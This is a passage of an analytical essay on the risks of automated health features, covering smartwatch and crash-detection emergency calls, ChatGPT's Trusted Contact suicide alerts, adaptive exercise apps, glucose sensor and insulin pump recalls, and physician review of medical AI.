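The narrow confidence interval covers only chance variation in the tourniquet test, not the possibility that real arrests look different. For instance, some people gasp or jerk after they collapse, and the first test requires a still arm. In January 2026, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues described, in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, what they believe is the first detailed case of a spontaneous arrest being detected automatically. A single case shows that detection is possible, but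 it can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

The false-call rate is given to two decimal places, but it is very uncertain because it is based on a single call. If such calls occur at random, one call in 21.67 user-years is compatible with a true rate between one per four user-years and one per 860. For a million wearers, that is between about 1,200 and 257,000 false calls a year, with a central estimate of about 46,000.

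Shah and Sunshine say it would take millions of person-years to capture hundreds of events, so it is reasonable to assume 100 events a year among a million wearers. The watch would detect 67 of them and make nearly 700 false calls for each true one.

In the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses, compared with 4% when nobody does. Shah and Sunshine infer that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones could save one life. Because the watch misses a third of arrests, it would save about one life for every nine unwitnessed arrests among wearers. On these assumptions, a million watches would save about 11 people a year, with around 4,300 false calls for each life saved.

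Even that is optimistic, because a watch can only phone for help, while a witness can also attempt resuscitation. Google also says the feature is not for people clinicians have identified as being at high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease. If those people don't use it, cardiac arrests will be rarer among the people who do.

The check for response seems worth the 35-second delay it adds. In one of the studies, it appeared 16 times and wearers cleared it 15 times. If that ratio held for a million wearers, removing the check would raise false calls from 46,000 to more than 700,000. Shah and Sunshine say that the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without resuscitation, so a 35-second delay would reduce it by about 4–6%.

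### False calls to emergency centres

The best-documented false calls come from ski resorts in the winter of 2022–23, just after Apple introduced Crash Detection. A skier who falls may stop as suddenly as a car in a collision, and may not notice the countdown before the call through thick clothing. Counts from that winter don't show how often a phone sold in 2026 calls by mistake.

In December 2022, The Colorado Sun reported that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, had taken 71 automated calls from skiers' devices in one weekend, none of them an emergency. According to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, the centre received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Digital Trends reported 134 similar false calls, mainly from iPhones, in less than six weeks in a resort area in Nagano, Japan.

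Each false call takes time to rule out. The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, told Fox Business that 155 false calls had used nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about 12 minutes each (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*). The county has one dispatcher on duty at a time. In Summit County, if a skier didn't answer the return call, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. The Livermore Fire District says responders have often had to track down the source of such a call and found someone unharmed who didn't know their device had dialled.

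At 12 minutes each, the 4,300 false calls per life saved in the loss-of-pulse example would take dispatchers about 860 hours. That might be a reasonable amount of time to spend saving a life, but a report of a stopped heart is also likely to send an ambulance straight away, which uses far more resources than a return call. Dispatchers' time also matters most when a real caller is on hold.

False calls can also make dispatchers less responsive. Summit County's Trina Dummer told the New York Times that the calls threatened to desensitise her staff, as MacRumors (2023) reports. In neighbouring Grand County, which was getting 20 to 30 automated calls a day, dispatchers often judged from the call itself that there was no emergency, and didn't call back unless there was some other sign of trouble. This was a sensible way to cope, but an unconscious skier can't speak and may give no other sign,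 so the feature is least useful to that skier where it has raised the most false alarms.

#### Who should fix it?

April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association told Fox Business that owners are accountable for what their devices do and should turn the feature off before they ski. Suzie Butterfield, a dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, asked skiers to leave it on, because somebody could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. AppleInsider reports that dispatchers in Utah were getting three to five crash alerts a day, so they could handle the alerts more easily than a centre in Colorado getting 20.

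The Colorado figures don't prove Butterfield wrong, because even if 4% of such calls were real emergencies, a run of 71 false ones would happen about one time in 18. Dummer doubted that her centre had ever had a real one, which suggests a much lower rate, but finding one dying skier could justify many wasted checks. A skier who follows Heinze's advice and turns the feature off may forget to turn it on again for the drive home. In Vail, two iPhones called 911 at the same moment after their owners were in a real car crash.

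Apple is better placed than either skiers or dispatchers to reduce accidental calls. It released software updates in late 2022, sent four employees to watch the Colorado dispatchers work for a day, and issued another update in early 2023. The release notes for the later update didn't explain what had changed, according to iMore's *iPhone 14's hapless Crash Detection feature tweaked in new iOS update*. Apple also told users not to hang up on an accidental call, according to MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023). If the user stays on the line to explain, the dispatcher doesn't have to call back.

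The countdown also seems to have changed. An older version of Apple's instructions describes a ten-second alert followed by a ten-second countdown, while a recent edition for India describes a ten-second alert followed by a 30-second countdown. If the longer countdown applies everywhere, a skier now has 40 seconds to notice the alarm instead of 20, but the automatic call for help for a bleeding driver goes out 20 seconds later.

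It isn't clear how much the updates helped. Apple told Summit County's sheriff that an update would reduce the number of automatic calls, but he said in December 2022 that it hadn't changed. The count rose in January, although there may also have been more skiers and more new phones on the slopes. Dave Rossi, a county official, suggested cancelling the call if the phone keeps moving after the impact. This would stop many false calls from skiers who get up and carry on, but it could also cancel the call for an injured skier who is still sliding downhill.

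Another option is for a monitoring service to screen alarms before they reach the emergency centre. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* covers 216 clients of such a service in the Czech Republic. Of their 4,409 alarms, 732 (16.6%) needed any intervention, so the service's staff dealt with the rest. Most of the alarms came from people pressing a button, often by accident, so the figure isn't a false-alarm rate for automatic detection. Screening suits falls better than cardiac arrest, where every extra conversation delays help.

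### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out an option for ChatGPT to alert a friend or relative when a user may be at risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the process. An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week, or the feature stays off. Either can end the arrangement later.

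From then on, automated systems monitor the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern. If they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of what OpenAI calls "specially trained people" then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

If the reviewers also find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app notification. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in with the user, but includes no transcript or details of the chat. The help page's sample message also says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe.

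This design answers much of the consent objection. The user opts in, the recipient agrees, which 911 centres never did, and OpenAI says it will not send a conversation to the reviewers without telling the user. The limited message protects what the user said, but it still reveals the fact that many users would most want to keep private. A contact who reads it at work also cannot tell whether to phone tonight or leave immediately.

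Trusted Contact is less suited to imminent danger. Its target of under an hour is fast for human review, but that is slow for someone who has already taken an overdose, and the contact still has to see the message. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the feature is not an emergency service. It is probably most useful for people whose danger builds over hours or days. For them, the most valuable step may come before the alert, when ChatGPT encourages them to reach out to their contact directly.

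Whether the alert to the contact counts as an automated safety-critical action depends on the reviewers' qualifications. If the reviewers are licensed clinicians, it doesn't, because a qualified person approves each message. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians advise it, but neither the announcement nor the help page gives the reviewers' qualifications.

No human reviews the notice to the user or the software's decision not to flag a conversation. If the software mistakes a novelist's work on a suicide scene for a real crisis, it could tell the novelist that a friend may soon be alerted. Reviewers also can't catch a crisis that the software misses, because they see only the conversations it flags. The Mount Sinai researchers found in January 2026 that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared inconsistently. Trusted Contact may use a different detector, so their figures can't be assumed to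 apply to it, but they are a reason to seek similar figures for Trusted Contact.

OpenAI's two descriptions of its trusted contact alerts don't give the share of dangerous conversations the software misses, the share of flags or sent alerts that are wrong, the number of alerts, or how often reviewers meet the one-hour target. These numbers matter because of the scale. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* cites OpenAI's statement that more than a million of its 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts. If 1% of that million had a trusted contact, the software would have to assess about 10,000 people a week, most of them probably not in immediate danger.

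#### Notifications to parents

Trusted Contact extends a feature OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which alerts parents or guardians when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress. As with Trusted Contact, trained staff review a case before OpenAI alerts the parents. Adults using Trusted Contact can choose who is alerted, such as a sister or neighbour, or choose nobody, while OpenAI's help page directs younger users who want such a feature to parental controls.

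The argument for sending an alert without asking the user first is in some ways stronger for teenagers. Parents are responsible for their children, usually live with them, and can remove pills or sit with them through the night. But parental authority is partly standing in for the teenager's consent, and it is a poorer substitute at 17 than at 13. The argument also holds only if the parent is a safe person to tell.

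### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that let Twitter users sign up for alerts about the people they followed. The app scanned those people's public tweets for phrases such as "tired of being alone" and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The people being monitored had not consented and were not notified of the alerts.

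Samaritans' main defence was that the tweets were already public. Critics replied that people who post publicly haven't thereby agreed to let software search their posts for signs of mental illness and send the results to a particular person. They also worried that a stalker or bully could subscribe and learn when a target was most vulnerable, and that people might stop talking about their distress. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good.

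Radar got consent only from the person receiving the alerts, whereas Trusted Contact gets it from both that person and the person being monitored. The complaint about secret monitoring therefore doesn't apply to Trusted Contact, but the critics' two practical worries still do.

### When the contact is the source of danger

A woman might name her husband as her trusted contact before he becomes violent, and later tell ChatGPT that she wants to die because she can't get away from him. If ChatGPT alerted him, he would learn that she had been talking about suicide, and could use that to punish her or to argue that she is unfit to look after their children. Leaving the transcript out of the alert would keep what she said about him private, but he would still know that she had been confiding in ChatGPT.

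She did consent when she added him, but that consent no longer covers the situation. She can remove him in the settings if she remembers that he is there. The warning that ChatGPT may notify him gives her a last chance to remove him, but the announcement doesn't say whether doing so would stop the alert. A violent partner with access to her phone could also have enrolled himself, since the invitation comes from her account and he is the one who accepts it.

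Even if the detection was accurate, the alert fails here because the contact who receives it cannot help. Reviewers could catch the problem, since they see the conversation in which the user names him as the threat, and OpenAI could instruct them to withhold the alert in such cases. A cancel button on the warning would also help. It would let some people in real danger block help, but users can already do that by removing their contact at any time. OpenAI could also ask users to confirm their contact every few months and offer a crisis service as an alternative recipient.

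A teenager with a violent parent is worse off because they have no other adult to choose as a contact. Always alerting a parent would endanger that child, so reviewers need the authority to withhold an alert and somewhere else to send the case. The problem is less serious in physical emergencies because an ambulance crew comes regardless of who the contacts are. But an alert after a car crash could reveal someone's location to an ex-partner they had moved away to escape.

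### When users stop disclosing distress

A user who knows that mentioning suicide can trigger an alert may decide not to mention it. The friend then gets no alert, and the user also loses help they were getting before, because nothing in the conversation prompts ChatGPT to show a helpline number or suggest a doctor.

Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on three quantities. Let h be the chance that the chatbot's own response helps a person who discloses suicidal thoughts, a the extra chance that an alert helps, and d the share of people who stop disclosing because of alerts. Without alerts, the chance of help is h. With them, it is (1 − d) × (h + a). Alerts do more good than harm if:

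d < a / (h + a)

If the chatbot's response helps 5% of people and alerts help another 5%, alerts are worth having unless they make more than half of users stop confiding in the chatbot. If alerts help only another 0.5%, because the software misses many cases and contacts often don't know what to do, they do net harm once about 9% of users stop confiding. These percentages are invented, but they show that an alert that helps few people can do net harm even if it deters only a small share of users. The calculation also treats all users alike, when those who stop confiding may be the ones most determined to die or most afraid of their contact.

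Optional enrolment should keep d low for adults, since they can decline to sign up or leave if they change their mind. Teenagers with linked accounts have less choice, so they seem more likely to go silent or move to another chatbot that isn't linked to their parents.

Warning users before each alert may also teach them which words to avoid. Dropping the warning would be worse, because people would find out about the alert from a worried friend and then stop trusting the system with anything they typed. It is better to explain clearly at enrolment what does and doesn't trigger an alert, so that someone who wants to talk about an old loss or a passing dark thought isn't afraid to.

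OpenAI could look for this effect by comparing how often enrolled users mention suicide before and after their first warning. A drop would be hard to interpret, because some users will have recovered and others will have stopped disclosing suicidal thoughts. A better test would offer enrolment to a random half of willing users and ask both halves some months later whether they had held anything back.

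## Automatic changes to exercise and treatment

In an automatic change, software alters what the user does or receives next. For example, an insulin pump can reduce its user's dose while they sleep, and a running app can add two kilometres to the next day's session without telling the user. If the software is wrong, the error affects the body before anyone has read an alert, and there may be no alert at all.

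How easily the user can object depends on how the software makes the change. Suppose a coaching app classifies a runner as ready to go from 10 km to 12 km. It could suggest 12 km and change the plan only if the runner accepts. It could make 12 km the default and offer a button for going back to 10 km. Or it could apply the change directly, for instance by speeding up a connected treadmill during a session.

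When a harder plan is the default rather than a suggestion, a runner who does nothing gets the harder plan instead of keeping the old one. The button also gives beginners less control than it seems to, since many use the app because they don't know how far to run.

### The feedback loop

An adaptive exercise plan repeats four steps. The app collects readings such as pulse, pace and sleep, along with the user's rating of how hard the last session felt. It uses these to estimate readiness, meaning how much training the user can cope with today. It then sets a new load, such as a distance, a speed or a weight. The user's response to that load provides the next readings.

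This loop can correct a bad first plan. If the opening sessions are too hard, the user's pulse and effort ratings rise and the app reduces the load. If a reading is misleading, however, the loop can't correct it, and the app may keep changing the load in the wrong direction.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman uses an app that adjusts her walking speed to keep her pulse near 120. Her doctor then prescribes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, for angina (chest pain from too little blood reaching the heart muscle). The app does not collect information about medicines. In the table, heart-rate reserve is the difference between her resting pulse and the highest pulse she can reach.

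| | Before the drug | On the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Resting pulse | 70 | 58 |
| Highest pulse she can reach | 165 | 130 |
| Pulse on her usual walk | 120 | 96 |
| Share of reserve used on her usual walk | 53% | 53% |
| Share of reserve used at a pulse of 120 | 53% | 86% |

Her usual walk is as demanding as before, but her pulse during it has dropped by 24 beats per minute. The app treats the drop as improved fitness and raises the speed a little each session until her pulse is back at 120. By then she is using 86% of her reserve instead of 53%, and the walk may be bringing on the angina the drug was meant to prevent.

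The app could have avoided this mistake by checking her effort ratings or how fast her pulse fell. Her effort ratings would have risen while her pulse stayed below target, and an app should hold the load steady when those two signals disagree. Fitness improves over weeks and months, so a drop of 24 beats within days probably has another cause. If she later stopped taking the drug, her pulse would rise and the same app would cut her load as if she had lost fitness.

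### Other ways the loop goes wrong

Illness and injury often don't show up in the data. *The feasibility of implementing and evaluating individualised digital prehabilitation* (2026) tested a digital exercise programme for people awaiting major surgery. One participant had a heart attack, with symptoms that began at work. The researchers judged it unrelated to the programme and withdrew the participant. A consumer app has no research team to withdraw a user who falls ill, so it might offer the next workout as usual.

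An app can also mistake pain for low motivation. In *Effectiveness of the Self-Directed mHealth Exercise Intervention re.flex*, a 2025 trial of an app for people with knee osteoarthritis, 27 of the 98 people given the app had dropped out by week 12. Seven adverse events led people to stop training, so as many as a quarter of the drop-outs may have stopped because of something like pain. An app that records only missed sessions can't distinguish those people from the ones who got bored, and may wrongly remind someone with a swollen knee to keep exercising.

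Small increases can add up to a large one. If an app lengthens a 20-minute session by 10% a week, the session lasts 63 minutes after 12 weeks. An app that compares each week only with the one before will not stop the increases, because each one looks reasonable on its own.

The loop can also reduce exercise. Suppose an app makes workouts easier whenever an inactive older user's pulse is high. The user does less and becomes less fit, so the same walk raises their pulse further, and the app makes the workouts easier again. Nobody would report this as an injury, but the user loses the benefit of exercise.

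Missing data can leave an app with no basis for adjusting exercise. In *Evaluation of a Novel eHealth Tool for Pulmonary Rehabilitation* (2025), a pilot trial in people with chronic lung disease, the 12 participants whose data the researchers could export had logged an average of 11.2 of 24 planned sessions, too few for the researchers to evaluate intensity or progression. An adaptive app with the same diary would have had to adjust exercise using too little data. People may also be most likely to skip logging on the days when they feel worst.

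### Plans written by language models

*The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, published up to June 2025, of exercise advice from large language models. It found safety flaws in the advice in 14 of them. In one, ChatGPT gave an invented patient with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina, a high-intensity plan with heavy lifting and rapid head movements. According to the review, this creates a severe risk of retinal detachment. In other studies, models recommended heavy deadlifts for people with a history of a slipped disc, starting loads too high for an obese beginner, and a running plan that progressed too quickly.

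The figure of 14 out of 24 is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how often a plan is unsafe. The review's definition of unsafe also ranges from a dangerous exercise to a missing health screen, and some of the 24 studies didn't assess a plan. Most of the studies that did assess plans used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Some of the errors were overly cautious. In one study, 53% of the inaccuracies involved telling people to get medical clearance when they didn't need it. In another, experts thought the plans were so safe that they might not work. But in one comparison, GPT-4's plans for people with past injuries scored higher than personal trainers' plans.

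The review's table lists three trials that compared AI plans with human experts' plans, and the human plan did better in all three. The abstract says AI plans did worse in five of six such trials, but two of the other trials compared AI with routine classes or no programme, and the sixth compared two versions of the AI. In one of the three trials with a human plan, a personal trainer supervised the group and adjusted the plan along the way. The trainer's advantage may have come from those adjustments, which is an argument for adaptive plans as long as the adjustments are good.

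Newer models still get mixed ratings. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write 45 plans for three invented patients: one with type 2 diabetes and obesity, one with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, and one recovering from colon cancer surgery. Three exercise specialists rated the plans. The average safety score was 3.69 out of 5 with the prompt that gave minimal information, which is probably the closest to what a consumer would type. It rose to 4.07 when the prompt included exercise guidelines and contraindications, but fell back to 3.69 with the most elaborate prompt.

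*Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation* (2026) reports a better result for cardiac rehabilitation (supervised exercise and education after a heart problem). DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote 30-day programmes for five invented heart patients. Expert reviewers gave the programmes an average safety score of 5.0 and found nothing clearly unsafe. But with only five plans, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Nobody followed the plans, so the study also can't show whether a remote programme would detect that a patient was getting breathless in week two.

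### Trials with patients

Trials of digital exercise programmes count adverse events, meaning unwanted medical events during the study, whatever their cause. In the re.flex trial, participants exercised on their own, guided by the app. The researchers judged 12 adverse events at least possibly linked to the app. Most were muscle or joint complaints, four needed medical care and none was serious. With no serious events among 98 people, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 people in a million users.

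Adverse events after surgery have also been about as common with digital programmes as with other rehabilitation. In *Home-Based Digital Exercise Program for Patients After Open Repair* (2026), a trial in people with a repaired Achilles tendon, 18 of 100 in the digital group and 22 of 100 in the comparison group had an adverse event, and three in each group had a serious one. *Digital Physiotherapeutic Ankle-Specific Training System for Patients With Chronic Ankle Instability* (2025) compared digital training with physiotherapy after ankle surgery. Four of 42 people in the digital group and five of 42 in the physiotherapy group had an adverse event. These patients all had a diagnosis and a recent operation on record, whereas someone who downloads an exercise app for ankle pain may have neither.

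Staff can change the plan when something goes wrong. *Mobile health delivered physical activity after mild stroke or transient ischemic attack* (2025) combined an app with supervised video sessions. Of 95 adverse events, 16 were related to the programme, mostly pain or sore muscles. The exercise sessions were modified or cancelled in response, and nobody dropped out because of these events. Eight of the 95 events were serious, including two deaths, but none of the eight was judged related to the exercise. The result supports using an app with human supervision, but can't show how the app would have performed without it.

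Many trials report too little about harm. *The Effect and Safety of App-Based Interventions for Populations With Osteoarthritis* (2025) pooled 12 trials, half of which didn't mention adverse events. Four trials reported such events, 59 among 197 app users and 48 among 200 people in usual care. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.12), but the data are also compatible with twice the odds of harm. *Effectiveness of digital pain management for older adults with musculoskeletal pain* (2025) found that 58% of studies reported on adverse events. In one of these, falls were more common in the digital group (19.4% compared with 14.6%).

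None of these trials tested the load adjustments in a mass-market watch or running app, so their adverse event rates don't apply to those products. Users may not find rates for those products elsewhere, because US wellness policy doesn't require them. FDA says it does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with its injury-reporting rules, and that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that the product is safe or effective. Unless an app's company has published its own injury data, the safety of the app's automatic changes is best treated as unknown.

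### False low glucose readings

Safety problems are much better documented for diabetes technology, because regulators treat glucose monitors and insulin pumps as medical devices and publish their recalls. These recalls show what can happen when a sensor error changes treatment.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned US users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and said it affected about 3 million sensors in the US, roughly half of them already used or expired. A person who sees a false low may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. If the false readings continue, each of these decisions raises their real glucose while the screen still shows a low number.

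According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue" as of 7 January 2026. Abbott's November notice had listed 736 severe events (57 in the US) and seven deaths (none in the US) as "potentially associated" with the fault.

Neither phrase means that the sensors caused the deaths. Press coverage has sometimes used stronger language. HealthDay (2025) wrote that FDA had "linked" the readings to the deaths, and Slovenske novice ran the headline *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!* ("The device should have saved their lives, but it killed them!"). The Slovenske novice article, which draws on NBC News, also reports a lawsuit in which a son alleges that false readings caused his father's death, but it gives no court finding to support the allegation.

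To show that a sensor caused an injury, investigators would need to know whether the sensor came from the faulty line, what the user's actual glucose level was, and whether the user changed treatment because of the reading. Some people with diabetes would have had a crisis anyway. In the study *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* (2026), people with type 1 diabetes had 0.15 hospital admissions per person for high blood sugar or ketoacidosis in the year before they started using an automated pump. At that rate, 100,000 people would have about 1,250 such admissions in a month even if every sensor were accurate. The reported count could also be too low, since users who didn't know about the fault had no reason to report it.

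The FDA advises users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. The Slovenian article describes Angela Ivery, 71, who went to an emergency department several times because her sensor warned of low glucose. A finger-prick test there showed a normal level. The advice works less well for someone who feels nothing unusual, and it depends on a person making the treatment decision.

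### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose monitor to a pump and uses software to adjust the dose, so many dosing decisions no longer involve the user. Tandem's Control-IQ+ software, for example, can raise, lower or suspend background insulin based on current and predicted glucose, and can give extra correction doses, according to FDA. If such a system received a falsely low glucose reading, it could reduce or suspend insulin without waiting for the user's decision.

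The automation is still partial. *Real-World safety, patient-reported outcomes, and glycemic metrics* (2026) notes that all commercially available systems need users to enter meals and physical activity, and that users need continuing training. If an app lengthens a run without telling the user, the activity they entered into the pump can be wrong, which matters because exercise usually lowers blood sugar.

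Automated insulin delivery systems are now standard care for people with type 1 diabetes who are able and willing to use them, and there is good evidence that serious events are rare. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (2025) reports 19 cases of severe low blood sugar and eight of ketoacidosis among 841 young people in trials. Seven of the eight ketoacidosis cases occurred in people using automated systems, a rate 2.24 times as high as in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42). That interval looks too narrow for eight events, only one of them in a comparison group, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

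The algorithm may not be the cause when people using automated insulin delivery develop ketoacidosis. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) found that ketoacidosis in trials was consistently attributed to a failed infusion set (the tube and needle that carry the insulin) or to people not using the device as instructed. But in one trial in very young children, 60% of those on automated delivery had an adverse event of some kind, compared with 32% on standard care.

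*Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a study of ordinary use, had more favourable results. Admissions for high blood sugar or ketoacidosis fell from 15 to six in the year after people started on the Omnipod 5 pump, and episodes of severe low blood sugar fell from eight to three. The study had no comparison group, and people may switch to a new pump after an unusually bad year, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

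FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software defect that appeared when a pump lost contact with its glucose sensor. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the missing trend incorrectly and could then give too much or too little insulin. The record lists only 85 Mobi units. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately, which would return the pump to its programmed insulin profile.

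A larger recall concerned blockage detection, a safety feature of Tandem Mobi insulin pumps. Some pumps detected blockages that weren't there and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. The interruption lasts longer if the user sleeps through the alarm or a muted phone doesn't play it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that Tandem had counted 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem as of 28 October 2026.

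### Limits on automatic change

Developers can limit the harm from a wrong change with checks before, during and after it. The first check is to screen users before they start. A proposal by He and colleagues sorts users into three groups. Healthy adults without symptoms could use a language model's plan for ideas. People with a controlled condition such as stable hypertension, older people with mild limitations and people with past injuries would need a qualified professional to approve every plan. People with unstable disease, such as those who had a heart attack in the past three months, should not use a language model's plan.

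This scheme would have put the woman in the beta-blocker example under professional review, but only if the app had asked about her health again after she developed angina. Answers given at sign-up soon go out of date. An app could repeat the main questions every month and after any long gap in training, and ask about new medicines whenever the user's pulse changes suddenly.

An app needs to limit the total increase in load as well as the size and speed of each step. It might allow increases of no more than 10% a week, and no more than 30% above the last load that a person had confirmed was comfortable. A third weekly increase of 10% would bring the total to 33%, so the app would have to stop and check first. These percentages are examples, and the right ones would depend on the user and the exercise. The app also should not raise a load based on missing or estimated readings. Control-IQ+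 went wrong in roughly that situation.

Symptom questions collect information that sensors can't. Before a session, the app could ask about chest pain, dizziness, fever and new injuries. After a missed session, it could ask why, and offer "it hurt" as an answer alongside "no time". The app must ask only a few questions, because users asked ten every morning will soon tap "no" to all of them.

A stop rule ends the session or freezes the plan when a danger sign appears. This is usually the safe choice in exercise. Someone who stops walking because of chest pain loses only a workout, and should get help at once. But stopping insulin can itself cause an emergency, as the false blockage alarms showed. A pump needs a stricter test before it suspends insulin because of a suspected fault, and a loud alarm when it does. FDA describes a separate Mobi fault in which the pump wrongly detected a motor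 problem and stopped completely. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025. Software cannot restart a pump that has stopped working. *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* (2026) reports that guidelines recommend that users of automated systems carry a backup way to inject insulin.

After a fault, the software can return to the last safe plan, as Tandem's pumps did when users turned off Control-IQ+. An exercise app would need to store the last load the user completed without trouble. But that plan may no longer be safe if the user's health or medication has changed. Someone who has spent two weeks in bed with flu should restart well below their old load, and someone on a new beta-blocker needs a new pulse target before returning to any plan that uses one.

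Human approval is the most expensive limit, so it is best reserved for changes above a set size and for users with a known risk. Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals similarly applies closer review at the start. However, approval depends on the reviewer's judgement, and exercise specialists can disagree widely. In the study by Choi and colleagues, three experts' total scores for the same plans had an agreement of 0.139 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One expert was consistently stricter than the other two, and the plans may also have been too alike for the experts to rank reliably. Even so, a plan could pass or fail depending on who reviewed it. A company should therefore specify in writing which exercises, loads and symptoms rule out a plan before asking anyone to approve one.

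## Review by a qualified human

Many doctors want qualified humans to review automated health decisions in general, including exercise plans. In a June 2026 letter, for example, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's Medical Licensing Board to press for physician oversight in the state's trial of AI prescription renewals.

The argument for mandatory review is that software makes dangerous errors and a clinician would stop them. It depends on five premises:

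1. A qualified person can recognise the error.
2. That person sees enough information to do so.
3. They judge the case independently of the machine.
4. They decide in time to change what happens.
5. The delay does less harm than the errors they catch.

Small weaknesses in review can combine to let many errors through. Suppose a clinician could recognise 90% of errors, has enough information to do so in 80% of those cases, and still accepts the machine's answer in 20% of the cases that remain. The clinician would then catch about 58% of the errors and approve the other 42%, which would reach the patient.

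### Approval before the patient gets advice

Google has built a version of its conversational AI, AMIE, that gives patients individual advice only after a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this version guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE.

One part of the software interviews the patient, draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation so the patient can correct it. A second part checks every reply before it goes out and removes any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. After the chat, a third part writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient.

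A primary care physician then opens the note, the draft message and the full transcript on one screen. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Doctors can check the transcript because a machine wrote the note. One note in the study left out that the patient might need hospital care, and a doctor who read only that note would have had to notice the omission. The follow-up option is for information the patient never mentioned, which wouldn't be in the transcript either.

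Vedadi and colleagues tested the design in 60 simulated text consultations with actors as patients. They compared g-AMIE with one group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups followed g-AMIE's rules, taking a history and drafting a note and message without giving advice. More experienced physicians reviewed the work of g-AMIE and both groups.

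Independent physicians, who didn't know which group had done the work, rated g-AMIE above both human groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. Decisions after review were also better when g-AMIE had done the first stage. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the less experienced physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to working this way.

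Every group's work went through the same review, so the differences between groups reflect the quality of the history and draft and don't measure the value of review. The clinicians were working under unfamiliar rules, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates their abilities. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took physicians less time than full consultations took in earlier research. If that holds in real clinics, one physician could cover more patients.

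The design suits a rash or a lingering cough, which can wait until a doctor opens the case. The design would be dangerous if the rule against individual advice also stopped the software from telling someone with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance. A consumer version would need an exception for clear danger signs.

### Supervision during the conversation

In the clinic study by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians watched 100 AMIE conversations live and never had to stop one. The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

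These patients were also at lower risk than a chatbot's ordinary users. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. A consumer service has to handle all of these people, including at night.

A chat that the supervisors didn't stop could still contain errors. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the final one in 10% of cases, according to the patients' records eight weeks later. The supervisors' stopping rules covered harm and distress, so an incomplete list would not normally be a reason to stop a chat. The patients then saw a clinician, who had the transcript and could consider other diagnoses.

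Under live supervision, a physician has to follow the whole conversation, so it saves no labour. It makes sense for the first hundred patients of a new system, but no company could offer it to a million patients.

It is cheaper to have doctors who are already on duty check each conversation soon after it ends. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes a service where this would be practical. The French health insurer Alan lets its members message doctors between 7 am and midnight, and in the summer of 2024 it added an AI agent called Mo to support the doctors. The service handled over 58,000 conversations in the first nine months of that year, or about 12 per opening hour.

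If each check took five minutes, checking every conversation would occupy one doctor full-time. Two or three doctors on shift could probably rate nearly all of Mo's conversations within 15 minutes. That delay wouldn't harm a patient who got bad advice about a skin cream, but a patient told to take another dose of a medicine might already have swallowed it. If the agent also answered at night, a conversation just after midnight would go unchecked for seven hours.

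### Reviewers who trust the machine

The premise that reviewers judge independently is the one that researchers have tested most directly, by measuring automation bias.

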